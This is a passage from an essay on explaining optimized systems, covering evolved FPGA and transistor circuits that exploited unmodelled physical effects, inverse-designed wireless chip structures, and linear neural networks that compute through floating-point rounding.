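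Thompson also loaded the final population of 50 circuits into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original region lost about 7 per cent of its score. An output at the wrong level for 7 per cent of one tone would lower the score by about that much. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the original region, its best circuit also lost some of its score, but a different member worked perfectly.

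These results mean that the timing effect must come from something the chip's cells have in common, since a flaw found only in the original corner could not have provided timing for a circuit elsewhere. Local differences seem to matter mainly for fine adjustment. The success of other members of the population may parallel a finding by Layzell, described in Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware*. He studied populations in which a fault disabled the best circuit but another member still worked, and found that traces of an earlier, quite different design had survived in them.

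Moving the circuit to a second chip is a harder test, because that chip may come from another batch. Thompson and Layzell gave no figure for how much worse the circuit performed on a second chip. Gordon and Bentley call the design not portable, which is fair by an engineer's standard, since the task called for a perfectly steady output. But a circuit that loses 7 per cent of its score in a new region still performs most of the task there.

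### Scoring each circuit on several chips

To address this, Thompson proposed changing what the search rewarded. He planned to use about ten chips of the same model from separate batches, so that they differed as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary within the permitted range. Every candidate would run on all the chips at once, so the extra tests would take no extra time, and its score would depend on its performance under all the conditions. He admitted that success was uncertain, because no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions.

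Such a scheme should also help an analyst, up to a point. A circuit that works on ten different chips cannot rely on the exact value of a property that varies among them, so the analyst has fewer physical quantities to investigate. But the circuit can still rely on a property that all ten share. The tone circuit's move to a new region suggests that its timing effect is one of these shared properties, so a portable version might have kept the effect, which would have left the logic diagram incomplete.

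Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, tried the plan with five chips. According to Gordon and Bentley, he first listed the conditions that affected the tone circuit: temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. He then let the final population of the first experiment continue evolving on the five chips, which he kept at the extremes of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. Gordon and Bentley mention no attempt to simulate or explain the resulting circuits.

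In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) ran a similar experiment under varied conditions and added a 6 MHz clock signal, which a circuit could use or ignore. In Gordon and Bentley's account, the evolved circuit used the clock. When the experimenters simulated its design in PSpice as a digital circuit, the simulation behaved exactly like the chip, which no simulation of the first tone circuit had done.

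The digital description was therefore enough to reproduce the new circuit's behaviour, although nothing in the set-up had required the circuit to be digital. But the simulated waveforms contained many transients, short-lived signals that die away before a circuit settles. Thompson hypothesised that evolution can find circuits that are properly digital, and therefore robust, but outside the range of designs people would consider. An analyst could still describe such a circuit at the wrong level. Gordon and Bentley report no explanation of how the new circuit worked.

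The experiment also added a clock at the same time as it varied the chip and temperature. Counting clock ticks gives the same result whether the chip is hot or cold, so under varied conditions a circuit that used the clock would have an advantage over one that timed its input with a stray capacitance. The circuit may have evolved to use the clock because of this advantage, or simply because the clock was available. A run with the clock but only one chip and one temperature would help to separate these possibilities.

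### Circuits that also have to work in a simulator

A group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was interested in a different kind of transfer, between a chip and a simulation of it. This matters for explanation because an analyst can inspect every voltage in a simulated circuit without disturbing it.

Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues built a chip with eight transistors and 24 switches to connect them. Their 1999 paper, *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*, describes the evolution of a circuit whose output current traces a bell curve as the input voltage rises. Some simulated runs rediscovered a human design. Others produced variants in which, on the diagram, a transistor's controlling terminal was connected to nothing. These circuits were possible because a switch that is off has a resistance of millions or billions of ohms and still lets a little current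 through. The group could explain connections that would otherwise have looked absurd because it knew how the switches leaked and because the variants differed from the human design in only two to four switch settings.

Only a fraction of the circuits evolved in simulation worked on the chip. Those evolved on the chip stayed stable on other chips, unlike the tone circuit. The tasks may explain the difference. The output of a bell curve depends only on the present input, so the circuit doesn't have to measure time as the tone circuit did.

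Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000), in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, then compared three ways of scoring candidates for an AND gate.

| Where candidates ran | Result in simulation | Result on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | worked | the best-scoring circuit failed; another good one worked |
| Chip only | the example shown failed | worked |
| Both | worked | worked |

In the mixed runs, the group either averaged each candidate's simulation and chip scores or tested it in just one of the two, chosen with equal probability. There were only five runs of each type, compared with about 20 for each unmixed method, but the six best circuits of the last generation always behaved similarly in simulation and on the chip. In preliminary experiments, the group also rewarded circuits for a mismatch between the two, which produced circuits that worked on the chip but failed in simulation. The choice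 of score can therefore push a search towards a chip's unmodelled properties or away from them.

Stoica and colleagues argue that circuits from mixed runs can use only hardware properties that the simulator includes, and that these circuits are more likely to follow common design rules. The experiment supports the first claim. They did not test the second, and a circuit can run correctly in a simulator while breaking every convention that makes circuits readable. They also identified a weakness in Thompson's plan. A circuit might work on all the test chips through an effect that no available model includes, and then nobody could analyse it in software.

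They described another hidden dependence that testing on extra chips might not reveal. Charge left behind by one candidate can affect the next one tested on the same hardware. Some circuits, especially those with unconnected transistor terminals, looked good during the rapid series of tests but could perform worse when the group tested them alone, without the previous candidate's leftover charge.

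A search can also exploit the quirks of a simulator. Gordon and Bentley mention analogue circuits that John Koza's group evolved in simulation but could not build, because they relied on behaviour such as extremely high currents. Simulations also set the temperature exactly. Tech Briefs, a magazine that reports on NASA technology, describes a simulated AND gate that evolved at 27 °C and deteriorated when the simulated temperature rose to 180 °C. Further evolution at the higher temperature nearly restored it.

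By 2004 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory group had identified several ways in which evolved logic gates failed outside their tests. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues describe an OR gate that worked for the input changes tested during evolution but responded very slowly to others. A NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, was correct over microseconds but wrong over seconds. Some gates could not drive copies of themselves. A human designer would take these requirements for granted, but the tests during evolution omitted them.

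The group therefore tested candidates on every input change that should alter the output, and ran each simulation long enough to expose slow failures. It also allowed inputs to connect only to the controlling terminals of transistors, so that the evolved logic gates could drive one another. The search produced a six-transistor gate that acts as NAND at one supply voltage and NOR at another. When the group had the gate manufactured, its measured behaviour closely matched the simulation. In simulation, the gate also tolerated supply variations of 10 per cent and worked at −20 °C and 200 °C, although the search had not scored candidates on either supply variation or temperature.

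The same paper raises the possibility that evolved circuits become easier to explain the closer they are to something a factory can make. This gate would have been a good test case because it has only six transistors and its simulation matched the silicon. But the paper gives only the gate's diagram and waveforms. It doesn't explain how the transistors switch the gate from NAND to NOR, or compare it with a less portable circuit.

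The clearest examples of people finding a design principle in evolved circuits come from searches that could not use stray physical effects. Gordon and Bentley describe work at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Japan, where researchers evolved networks of logic gates in simulation and prohibited feedback loops. Without loops, the final output does not depend on the timing of individual gates, so the circuits behave the same on any chip that meets its specification. Julian Miller's group also evolved loop-free circuits from standard gates, including adders for one-bit and two-bit numbers. They inspected many of these adders and recovered the principle of the ripple adder, in which each stage passes a carry to the next.

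Engineers already knew that principle, which must have made it easier to recognize. The group also evolved two-bit and three-bit multipliers that were much more compact than conventional ones, and used data-mining software to look for principles in them. Restricting a search to ideal gates removes the unmeasured variables, but people still may not recognize the solution.

### Revivals on modern chips

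Experiments like Thompson's largely stopped when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, because manufacturers kept the configuration formats of later chips secret. In 2015 two engineers presented a reverse-engineered description of the format for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip. Whitley and colleagues used this description in 2021 to evolve unclocked circuits in a column of 96 logic blocks.

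They first tested how a simple hand-designed circuit transferred between chips, which Thompson's work had not done. The circuit passed a signal through all the blocks in sequence and oscillated at a rate set by their delays. On four chips of the same model at room temperature, its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, so the chips' natural speeds differed by about 6 per cent.

The evolved oscillator had a far slower target, about one pulse per millisecond, and fared much worse. On two other chips it produced no measurable output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz, with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, no output appeared for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up.

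The circuit was erratic even on the chip where it evolved. Its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz, and its output was a steady high voltage with irregular dips, which the counter registered as pulses. The search ran for 100 generations with one-second measurements, which did not force the pulses to be evenly spaced. The failed transfers therefore show that an evolved circuit can fail completely on a chip whose speed differs by a few per cent, but not that every circuit evolved on this chip would be so fragile. Whitley and colleagues did not move the circuit to another region, and the column they used was already the largest continuous block available. They did not explain how the oscillator worked and said the reasons for its sensitivity needed more study.

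*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported replicating the tone experiment itself, with a successful tone discriminator on an iCE40. The new set-up could reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches. The abstract mentions no test on a second chip and no analysis of how the circuit distinguishes the tones. Faster reconfiguration could help with both, since each ablation and each attempt to move a circuit requires a new configuration.

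Further experiments can use *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source program for evolving circuits on the iCE40. It can score a circuit by the number of pulses it produces, by how much its output varies, or by both. In 1996, Thompson proposed rewarding circuits that work on several chips, but none of the program's documented scoring options does this.

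## Evolved circuits that used their surroundings or their material

Layzell, who had helped Thompson analyse the tone circuit, later ran a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal. Some of the circuits that scored well generated no such signal of their own. Bird and Layzell concluded in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The search had produced a radio receiver, which included the equipment Layzell had designed to make evolved circuits easier to analyse.

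### A board built for probing

In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) wanted an alternative to commercial chips because they are hard to probe and limit experimenters to the manufacturer's choice of basic components. Experimenters therefore can't test whether evolution would do better with other components.

His board has about 1,500 electronic switches arranged in a triangular grid of wires. Up to six smaller boards plug into it and carry whatever components the experimenter chooses, such as single transistors. A computer can connect these components in any combination by opening and closing the switches. The connections are exposed, so an analyst can attach an oscilloscope to any of them.

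Analysts still could not probe inside the switches, which are semiconductor devices packed 128 to a chip. A closed switch behaves roughly like a 50-ohm resistor, but it also has a little capacitance and inductance that a circuit might use. Layzell proposed testing for this by transferring the circuit to different switches, or to an ordinary board with plain resistors in place of the switches.

He first tried to evolve a NOT gate, whose output is high when its input is low, and vice versa. One run started from a poor hand-made gate with a single transistor. After about 470 generations its score had tripled, although the circuit was essentially the same. The gate needed a low resistance between the transistor and the 0-volt line, and the search had connected them through every spare path. Together, these parallel paths had a lower resistance than one alone. A diagram that drew each closed switch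 as a perfect connection would not have shown the improvement.

Another run started from random configurations, with two transistors available. After 2,500 generations, it produced a nearly perfect NOT gate that should not have worked, because it had no connection to the 0-volt line. Layzell found that the current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope monitoring the output. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type barely changed the score, so the gate did not depend on a peculiarity of the originals. Bird and Layzell add that the gate worked in simulation when a resistor represented the oscilloscope. Ablation, a transfer test and simulation all supported this explanation.

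### How the search built a radio

Slow oscillators usually need large capacitors for timing. These are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. He supplied ten transistors and set a target of 25,000 cycles per second.

A network of transistors oscillates only if the voltages in it are set precisely, and a random network almost never meets this condition. Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed the difficulty. Layzell therefore added a reward for any output signal, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start:

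fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the size of the output signal and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, and k is a constant of the measuring equipment. The ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency is close to 1 when the frequency is steady. The final bracket is largest when f equals the target.

For frequencies of 60 Hz or less, the formula counted only *a*, so a circuit could not earn the frequency reward by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. Layzell had foreseen this outside signal and excluded it, but the formula still rewarded any other signal near the target that stayed steady for the two milliseconds of sampling, whether or not the circuit had generated it.

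Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency, with outputs of at least 100 millivolts. When Layzell examined some other high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope, he saw only 10 to 50 millivolt signals with rapidly fluctuating frequencies. The PCs' radio signals had apparently been steady enough during the short sampling period to earn these circuits a good score.

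A radio receiver needs an aerial, and its input must draw very little current because the aerial supplies so little. According to Bird and Layzell, the copper tracks of the motherboard served as the aerial and connected to an open switch, which served as the input. An open switch is a gap on a circuit diagram, but the real switch had an impedance (resistance to a changing current) of at least 100 million ohms, so it drew little enough current to suit a receiver.

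Part of the evidence for the input is that many of the circuits that did not oscillate gave a higher output voltage when someone's hand came close. The voltage stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed. An electrometer, which measures electric charge, responds in this way because its input draws almost no current. This supports the account of the open switch but does not identify the transmitter. Bird and Layzell describe no trial with the PCs switched off or the board shielded, either of which would have been a direct test. They also do not trace the signal through the transistors.

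Their explanation of the radio is therefore an outline, but it includes things that no list of the circuit's components would contain. Someone who studied only the switch settings would have found neither the aerial nor the source of the signal.

### The oscillators that worked

Layzell could say less about the ten circuits that worked as intended. Probing a typical one showed that it did not use beats between faster oscillations. When he replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the circuit did not oscillate. Bird and Layzell thought the switches almost certainly played an important part. The motherboard gave access to the transistors and wiring, but they could measure only the signals entering and leaving the switches.

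Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading the configuration restarted the oscillation whether the iron was on or off. The circuits apparently needed to start in a particular electrical state, and the tiny disturbance in the power supply had knocked them out of it. An analyst who only unplugged the iron, as an ablation, might have wrongly concluded that it was part of the circuit, as the oscilloscope had been part of the NOT gate.

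A further test supported this. When the computer set the same switches in a different order, the circuit failed to oscillate. Bird and Layzell suggested that the circuit needed a charge that the original order had left somewhere. Both orders produced the same connections, so an explanation of why only one worked had to include the order as well as the connections.

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve a new kind of sensor in simulation, because the programmer must specify in advance how the surroundings can affect the circuit. The same requirement limits how well simulation can explain an evolved circuit. If an analyst leaves the PCs out of the model, the simulated radio won't work, however accurately the model represents the transistors. Bird and Layzell accept that constraining evolution can make circuits more transparent, but only by excluding unconventional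 solutions like the radio.

### Transistor arrays that should match a simulation

Physicists at Heidelberg University tried to evolve unconventional circuits that people could still explain. *Intrinsic Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using a CMOS FPTA Chip* (Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel, 2003) describes their chip, which has 256 cells that each act as one transistor of adjustable size. The group wanted people to understand the evolved circuits by simulating them and applying ordinary design experience, so each cell has an amplifier that lets the analyst read internal voltages and estimate some of the currents.

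The group's early experiments evolved logic gates in a block of 25 cells. In *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*, Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel report good NOR, NAND, AND and OR gates that worked on two chips. They show a diagram of the best NOR gate but had not found a straightforward explanation of how it works, although the textbook version needs only four transistors.

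Some circuits also used the order of the tests. In one set of runs, the equipment always raised one input voltage step by step from 0 to 5 volts. Many circuits that succeeded in these runs performed badly when the voltages arrived in another order, so they must have relied on something that carried over from one test to the next. Presenting the voltages in random order during evolution largely prevented this.

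A circuit that worked on two chips did not necessarily work in simulation. Trefzer's *Evolution of Transistor Circuits* (2006) tested this with a new genetic algorithm that was meant to produce transferable circuits and rejected loose ends, such as a transistor terminal connected to nothing. *A Modular Framework for the Evolution of Circuits*, by Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, states that circuits from this algorithm work in simulation as well as on hardware.

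The thesis reports less favourable results. Trefzer made 50 evolutionary runs for each of six logic gates and kept the best circuit from each run. About 50 to 70 per cent of these circuits failed in the simulation, which represented the transistors and the average resistance of the switches between them. At least one circuit of each type worked as well in simulation as on the chip. Trefzer did the same for comparators, circuits that indicate which of two voltages is higher. About half failed when the simulation calculated only their settled outputs, and about three-quarters failed when it followed their signals over time.

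The logic gates nevertheless worked equally well on all three chips Trefzer tried, and the comparators were only slightly worse on chips other than the one they had evolved on. Trefzer concluded that the search had not exploited manufacturing differences between the chips. So the circuits that failed in simulation must have depended on something that all three chips had and the simulation lacked.

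Trefzer identified two likely causes of the failures. Some circuits connected the controlling terminals of two transistors only to each other, so their behaviour depended on leftover charge, as in some of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's circuits. Others joined signals directly before any transistor had processed them, which Trefzer suspected was the main cause. One of these circuits behaved like a comparator on the chip and in a simulation that included the resistance of the switches. In a simulation with plain transistors and no switch resistance, it behaved only as an inverter. Removing the resistance was an ablation that nobody could have performed on the chip, and it showed that the circuit relied partly on the switches to work as a comparator.

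The best NAND, AND and OR gates did work in a simulation with plain transistors, and Trefzer could explain them. In all three, one group of transistors pulls a shared point in the circuit towards 5 volts while another pulls it towards 0, and the two inputs determine which group is stronger. An inverter at the output then turns the voltage at that point into a clear 0 or 1. The search had adjusted the inverter's switching point so that the gate gives the right answer. The textbook gates in the group's papers don't rely on two groups of transistors pulling against each other. The evolved gates might cause trouble in a larger system because they can disturb their input signals.

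These gates are good evidence that an unfamiliar circuit can be explained once it no longer depends on the switches. But there are only three of them, and Trefzer selected them because they worked in the simplest simulation. The NOR, XOR, XNOR and comparator circuits he examined did not work in it.

### Computing with a liquid-crystal display

Other experimenters chose materials not designed for computing. Bird and Layzell describe a device that the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. Pask trained the device in about half a day to tell a 50 Hz sound from a 100 Hz one by supplying more current whenever it responded as he wanted.

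*Evolution in Materio*, by Harding, Miller and Rietman, describes a similar experiment with liquid crystal from an ordinary display. Its molecules tend to point in the same direction but have no fixed positions, and a voltage can change their alignment. Simon Harding and Julian Miller removed the glass panel from its electronics and placed it on a board with 64 contacts. A computer could connect each contact to the input tone, the measuring equipment, 0 volts or one of five adjustable voltages, or leave it unconnected. The genetic algorithm chose the connections and the voltages.

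The task resembled Thompson's. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for a 100 Hz square wave and rise above 0.1 volts for a 5 kHz one. A circuit's score was the percentage of measurements on the correct side of this threshold. Each run had 40 candidates and lasted up to 100 generations of about a minute each.

Harding and colleagues say that not all attempts succeeded, but they don't give the number of attempts or successes. They show the response of one successful discriminator. Its output was unstable, but it was high most of the time for the fast tone and low most of the time for the slow one. This was enough to distinguish the tones, though Thompson's circuit produced steady voltages.

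Harding and colleagues assume that the display was acting as a network of resistors and capacitors, which can respond differently to fast and slow signals. Liquid crystal between two electrodes behaves electrically like such a network. However, they did not know the panel's internal structure or electrical characteristics, and they acknowledge that more work was needed to prove that the liquid crystal was responsible.

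They thought the board's switches were unlikely to be involved because their capacitance, at most 20 picofarads, seemed too small. But its effect depends on the resistance through which it charges or discharges. With one of the board's 4,700-ohm protective resistors, the time constant is about 0.1 microseconds, far too short to matter when the faster tone stays high for 100 microseconds. If the charge had to leak through an open switch of 100 million ohms, like those on Layzell's board, the time constant would be 2 milliseconds. That is between the 0.1 milliseconds the fast tone stays high and the 5 milliseconds the slow tone does. Running the experiment without the display, or with known resistors and capacitors in its place, would help to settle the question.

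A more basic obstacle to analysis was that a successful configuration no longer worked when Harding and Miller reloaded it. The behaviour returned if they let the population containing it evolve for another two or three generations. They attributed this to instability somewhere in the system but could not say whether the liquid crystal or another component caused it. An analyst who tried an ablation could not have told whether a failure came from the ablation or from reloading.

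### Wireless chips that look arbitrary

An optimized design can look just as strange when its physics is completely modelled. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits* (Nature Communications, 2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues designed the metal structures that guide and combine signals on high-frequency wireless chips. Engineers usually start from a regular shape, such as a line or a loop, and adjust its dimensions. The Princeton-led team allowed arbitrary shapes and used deep learning to find ones with the required behaviour. Many of the resulting layouts look random to a human.

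Each structure has several ports, where signals enter and leave. At any one frequency, its effect on them is

b = S a

where a lists the waves entering the ports, b lists the waves leaving them, and S is a table of numbers that says how much of each incoming wave reaches each port and with what delay. The layout and materials determine S through Maxwell's equations, the standard laws of electricity and magnetism. A field simulation solves these equations for a given layout and so predicts what an arbitrary-looking pattern will do.

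Kaushik Sengupta, who led the project, said in Princeton's announcement that humans cannot really understand the structures, and news outlets repeated the remark. This is true in that an engineer cannot look at a layout, divide it into familiar parts and say what each one is for. But people know how the chips work well enough to calculate a layout's behaviour from known physics, and the design method depends on this. An analyst can also use a field simulation to find the current at any point in the metal, or remove a small piece and calculate how S changes.

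The wireless structures have no readable parts. Their mechanism is known, but the simulation describes them at the wrong level. In the evolved radio, by contrast, Bird and Layzell could identify an aerial, an input and an amplifier, but a model of the motherboard could not have predicted the radio's output without including the PCs in the laboratory. For Layzell's ten working oscillators, the analysts had neither a list of parts with known functions nor a simulation that oscillated.

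## Linear networks that compute with rounding

Layzell could not measure the voltages inside the switches of his oscillators, but anyone with a neural network's weights and program can record every number it computes. People can still misdescribe the network if it uses rounding to compute, because its equations leave rounding out. The clearest cases are linear networks, since their equations describe only linear functions.

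### Why linear layers should collapse

A layer of an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and then applies an *activation function*, a simple nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a linear network the last step is missing. Two such layers compute

h = W₁x + b₁

y = W₂h + b₂

Substituting the first line into the second gives

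y = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂W₁ is another table of weights, so the two layers do no more than one. The same substitution reduces a stack of any depth to one layer. This would let an analyst read from a single table how much each input contributes to each output.

One linear layer cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The layer's output for bits a and b has the form ma + nb + c, so the outputs for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to m + n + 2c, and so do the outputs for (0,1) and (1,0). But for exclusive-or, the first pair must add up to 0 and the second to 2.

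Rounding removes this limit. Take the following calculation, which uses only additions and subtractions, and round after each one:

s = a + b

output = s − ((s + 2048) − 2048)

On paper everything cancels and the output is always 0. The machine's answer depends on the number format.

| s | Single precision | Half precision | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

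Single precision can represent 2048, 2049 and 2050, so its results agree with the algebra. In half precision, the representable numbers just above 2048 are 2 apart. The sum 2049 falls midway between 2048 and 2050, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 2048. Adding and then subtracting 2048 therefore turns 1 into 0 but leaves 2 unchanged. Subtracting the result from s gives the exclusive-or of a and b. In bfloat16, the representable numbers just above 2048 are 16 apart, so all three sums become 2048 and the output is a + b.

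The same weights compute three different functions, and only the first matches the equations. The order of operations matters too. If the program calculates (s − (s + 2048)) + 2048 instead, half precision still gives exclusive-or, but bfloat16 always gives 0. A processor that keeps its running total in single precision and rounds only at the end would give 0 in all three formats.

### A threshold near zero

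Jakob Foerster trained a network to use an effect of this kind and described it in OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017). He exploited the gap around zero in single precision, where the smallest positive normal number is 2⁻¹²⁶. Subnormal numbers can fill this gap, but TensorFlow, the software he used, replaced them with zero in its own operations, which is called flushing. The library that multiplied matrices on the graphics processor kept them. A subnormal value could therefore stay nonzero through a matrix multiplication and become zero when TensorFlow then added a bias.

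The post shows how flushing affects ordinary addition. With m = 2⁻¹²⁶, the exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. If the machine adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0.9m, flushes this to zero, and ends with m. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6m, flushes this to zero, and ends with 2.5m.

Foerster's network read images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, then two layers of 512 units and ten outputs, with no activation functions. The program divided the results of the first layer by 2¹²⁵ and multiplied the final outputs by 2¹²⁵. On paper these steps cancel. On the machine, any first-layer result between −1/2 and 1/2 became smaller than 2⁻¹²⁶ and turned into zero. With the scaling undone, the effect on a value v is

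f(v) = 0 if |v| < 1/2, and f(v) = v otherwise

The same threshold applied to the sums in the later layers when TensorFlow added their biases. Values beyond the threshold kept all their fraction bits, so the rest of the calculation was nearly exact. The network therefore had an activation function that the program did not define.

Gradient descent misses this function for the same reason that it misses the staircase produced by adding and subtracting 256 in bfloat16. It uses backpropagation, which computes derivatives by working backwards through the operations and applying a stored rule to each. For division by 2¹²⁵, the rule gives a slope of 2⁻¹²⁵ even where the machine flushes the result to zero. The software therefore adjusts the weights as if the network were linear.

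Evolution strategies avoid the problem because they use only scores. Foerster reported these results:

| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with very small activations | over 99% | 96.7% |

The two runs differ in both training method and activation size, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of flushing. A better training method could help even a truly linear network, but only up to the accuracy of the best single layer. A direct test would run the evolved weights without the factor of 2¹²⁵, or on a machine that keeps subnormal numbers throughout. Either change would make the network almost exactly linear, so its accuracy should fall. The post does not report such a test.

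### Training with a table of slopes

Tom Murphy, writing as Tom 7, did run a test of this kind in *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), using a different source of rounding. The paper appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, from a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University. It is full of jokes, but the experiments are real. Murphy wanted to refute a professor who had taught him that activation functions must be nonlinear.

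Murphy used only addition and multiplication by constants, in half precision. His main activation function, grad1, multiplies its input by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times and then by 1.3232421875. In exact arithmetic its graph would be a straight line with a slope of about 1.04, but rounding in half precision makes it a zigzag.

The rounding rule explains the zigzag. Each multiplication should reduce a number x by x/2048. In half precision, this amount is at least half the distance to the next number down and at most all of it. Rounding therefore moves x down to the next half-precision number, unless x is so small that it stays where it is. Starting from 1, 500 multiplications move x down 500 places to 1 − 500/2048, or about 0.756, whereas exact arithmetic gives 0.783. The final multiplication brings the result back to 1.

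Half precision has 1,024 numbers in each doubling, so a shift of 500 places moves some numbers into the range below, where the spacing is finer, and leaves others at the same spacing. The graph's slope therefore alternates between about 0.66 and 1.32, changing twice in every doubling.

Murphy could not find a formula for the derivative of grad1. But half precision has only 65,536 bit patterns, so he calculated the function for all of them and measured its slopes from the table, smoothing out the smallest steps. He then used these slopes to train the network by ordinary gradient descent. The software kept the weights in single precision while adjusting them, but rounded to half precision after every operation in the forward pass. An earlier attempt to do everything in half precision had worked badly.

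Gradient descent can therefore train a network to rely on rounding if someone supplies slopes that account for the rounding. Foerster ran into difficulty because the standard rules for derivatives describe exact arithmetic.

Murphy compared grad1 with the leaky rectifier, a standard nonlinear function, and with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. He tested the networks on MNIST, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and on chess positions, where a network had to predict which side was winning according to the chess program Stockfish. He also used the algebra above to collapse each linear network into a single layer.

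| Activation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky rectifier | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.17% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.92% |
| grad1, collapsed | 39.19% | 30.58% | 58.19% |
| Identity | 81.96% | 41.07% | 75.98% |
| Identity, collapsed | 81.98% | 41.04% | 75.98% |

The collapsed grad1 network has the same equations as the original, but its accuracy on MNIST is 58 points lower, which is strong evidence that the original depends on rounding. The size of the drop doesn't measure how much rounding contributes, because the straight line is a poor substitute for grad1 even where the zigzag is unimportant, and the mismatch can build up from layer to layer.

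The identity network is a fairer comparison, since Murphy trained it without grad1 from the start. The grad1 network beat it by 15 points on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on chess. The MNIST gap may still overstate the benefit of grad1, because Murphy's linear network was probably far from the best possible. Foerster's linear network reached 92 per cent with backpropagation, and Murphy admits that his home-made training software is worse than the standard packages. Even so, grad1's 97.29 per cent on MNIST is well above either linear result.

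Murphy also tried adding 64 and then subtracting it, which rounds values between −1 and 1 to 49 levels. Networks using this rounding scored less than 3 points above the identity network on the image tasks and slightly below it on chess. He writes that collapsing these networks made them worse in every case, but in his chess figures the collapsed version scored 75.78 per cent and the original 75.41. A network may therefore contain a lot of rounding without making much use of it.

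The two identity networks should give identical answers, but their accuracy differs by 0.02 points on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Murphy took this as a hint that ordinary deep networks may use rounding internally. The differences are tiny and have opposite signs, so they show only that rounding changes a few answers.

He went on to build much larger calculations by hand and by computer search. One was a library for eight-bit whole numbers that computes exclusive-or on the same principle as the example above. With this library he replaced the processor in an emulator of the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s games console, so that every instruction ran on half-precision addition and multiplication by constants, apart from access to memory. The emulator needed more than five hours to play 36 seconds of *Super Mario Bros.*

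### What floating-point networks can represent

Murphy's emulator suggests that rounding can support any calculation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. Under the classical theorem, which assumes exact real numbers, a network with a suitable nonlinear activation function can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem cannot hold for linear networks, because their layers collapse into a single linear function.

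The result is stronger in floating point. For any function of inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, some network outputs exactly the function's value rounded to the format, even when the activation function is the identity. Hwang and colleagues also proved that programs that use only floating-point additions, multiplications and constants can reproduce any floating-point program that takes finite inputs and eventually stops. Their theorems cover half precision, bfloat16 and single precision.

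The proof constructs the network in stages:

1. Choose a threshold z. Some layers use rounding to merge all inputs up to z into one number and all larger inputs into the next number in the format.
2. Further layers turn these two numbers into 0 and a fixed nonzero value. The result is a detector that shows which side of z the input is on.
3. Combinations of detectors pick out ranges of inputs, and then arbitrary sets of inputs.
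4. A weighted sum of these detectors produces the required output for every input.

Adding 2048 in half precision performs a small version of the first stage, since it merges 0 and 1 but keeps 2 separate.

The finished network is in effect a lookup table. For a function with no negative values, the last stage uses one detector for every positive floating-point number up to the function's maximum. If the maximum is 1, that means more than a billion detectors in single precision. The proof therefore does not show whether training would find such a network, or whether a network of practical size could compute the same function. But it does show that analysts cannot rule out any function just because every layer of a deployed network is linear on paper.

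The theorem assumes that the machine adds numbers from left to right and rounds activation functions correctly. Graphics processors often do neither. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks* (Park, Hwang et al., 2026) extends the result to any order of addition and to activation functions with small errors. It lists many common activation functions that qualify, but not the identity. It also shows that a network cannot represent every function unless its first layer can map every two different inputs to different outputs. A correctly rounded cosine fails this requirement in several floating-point formats.

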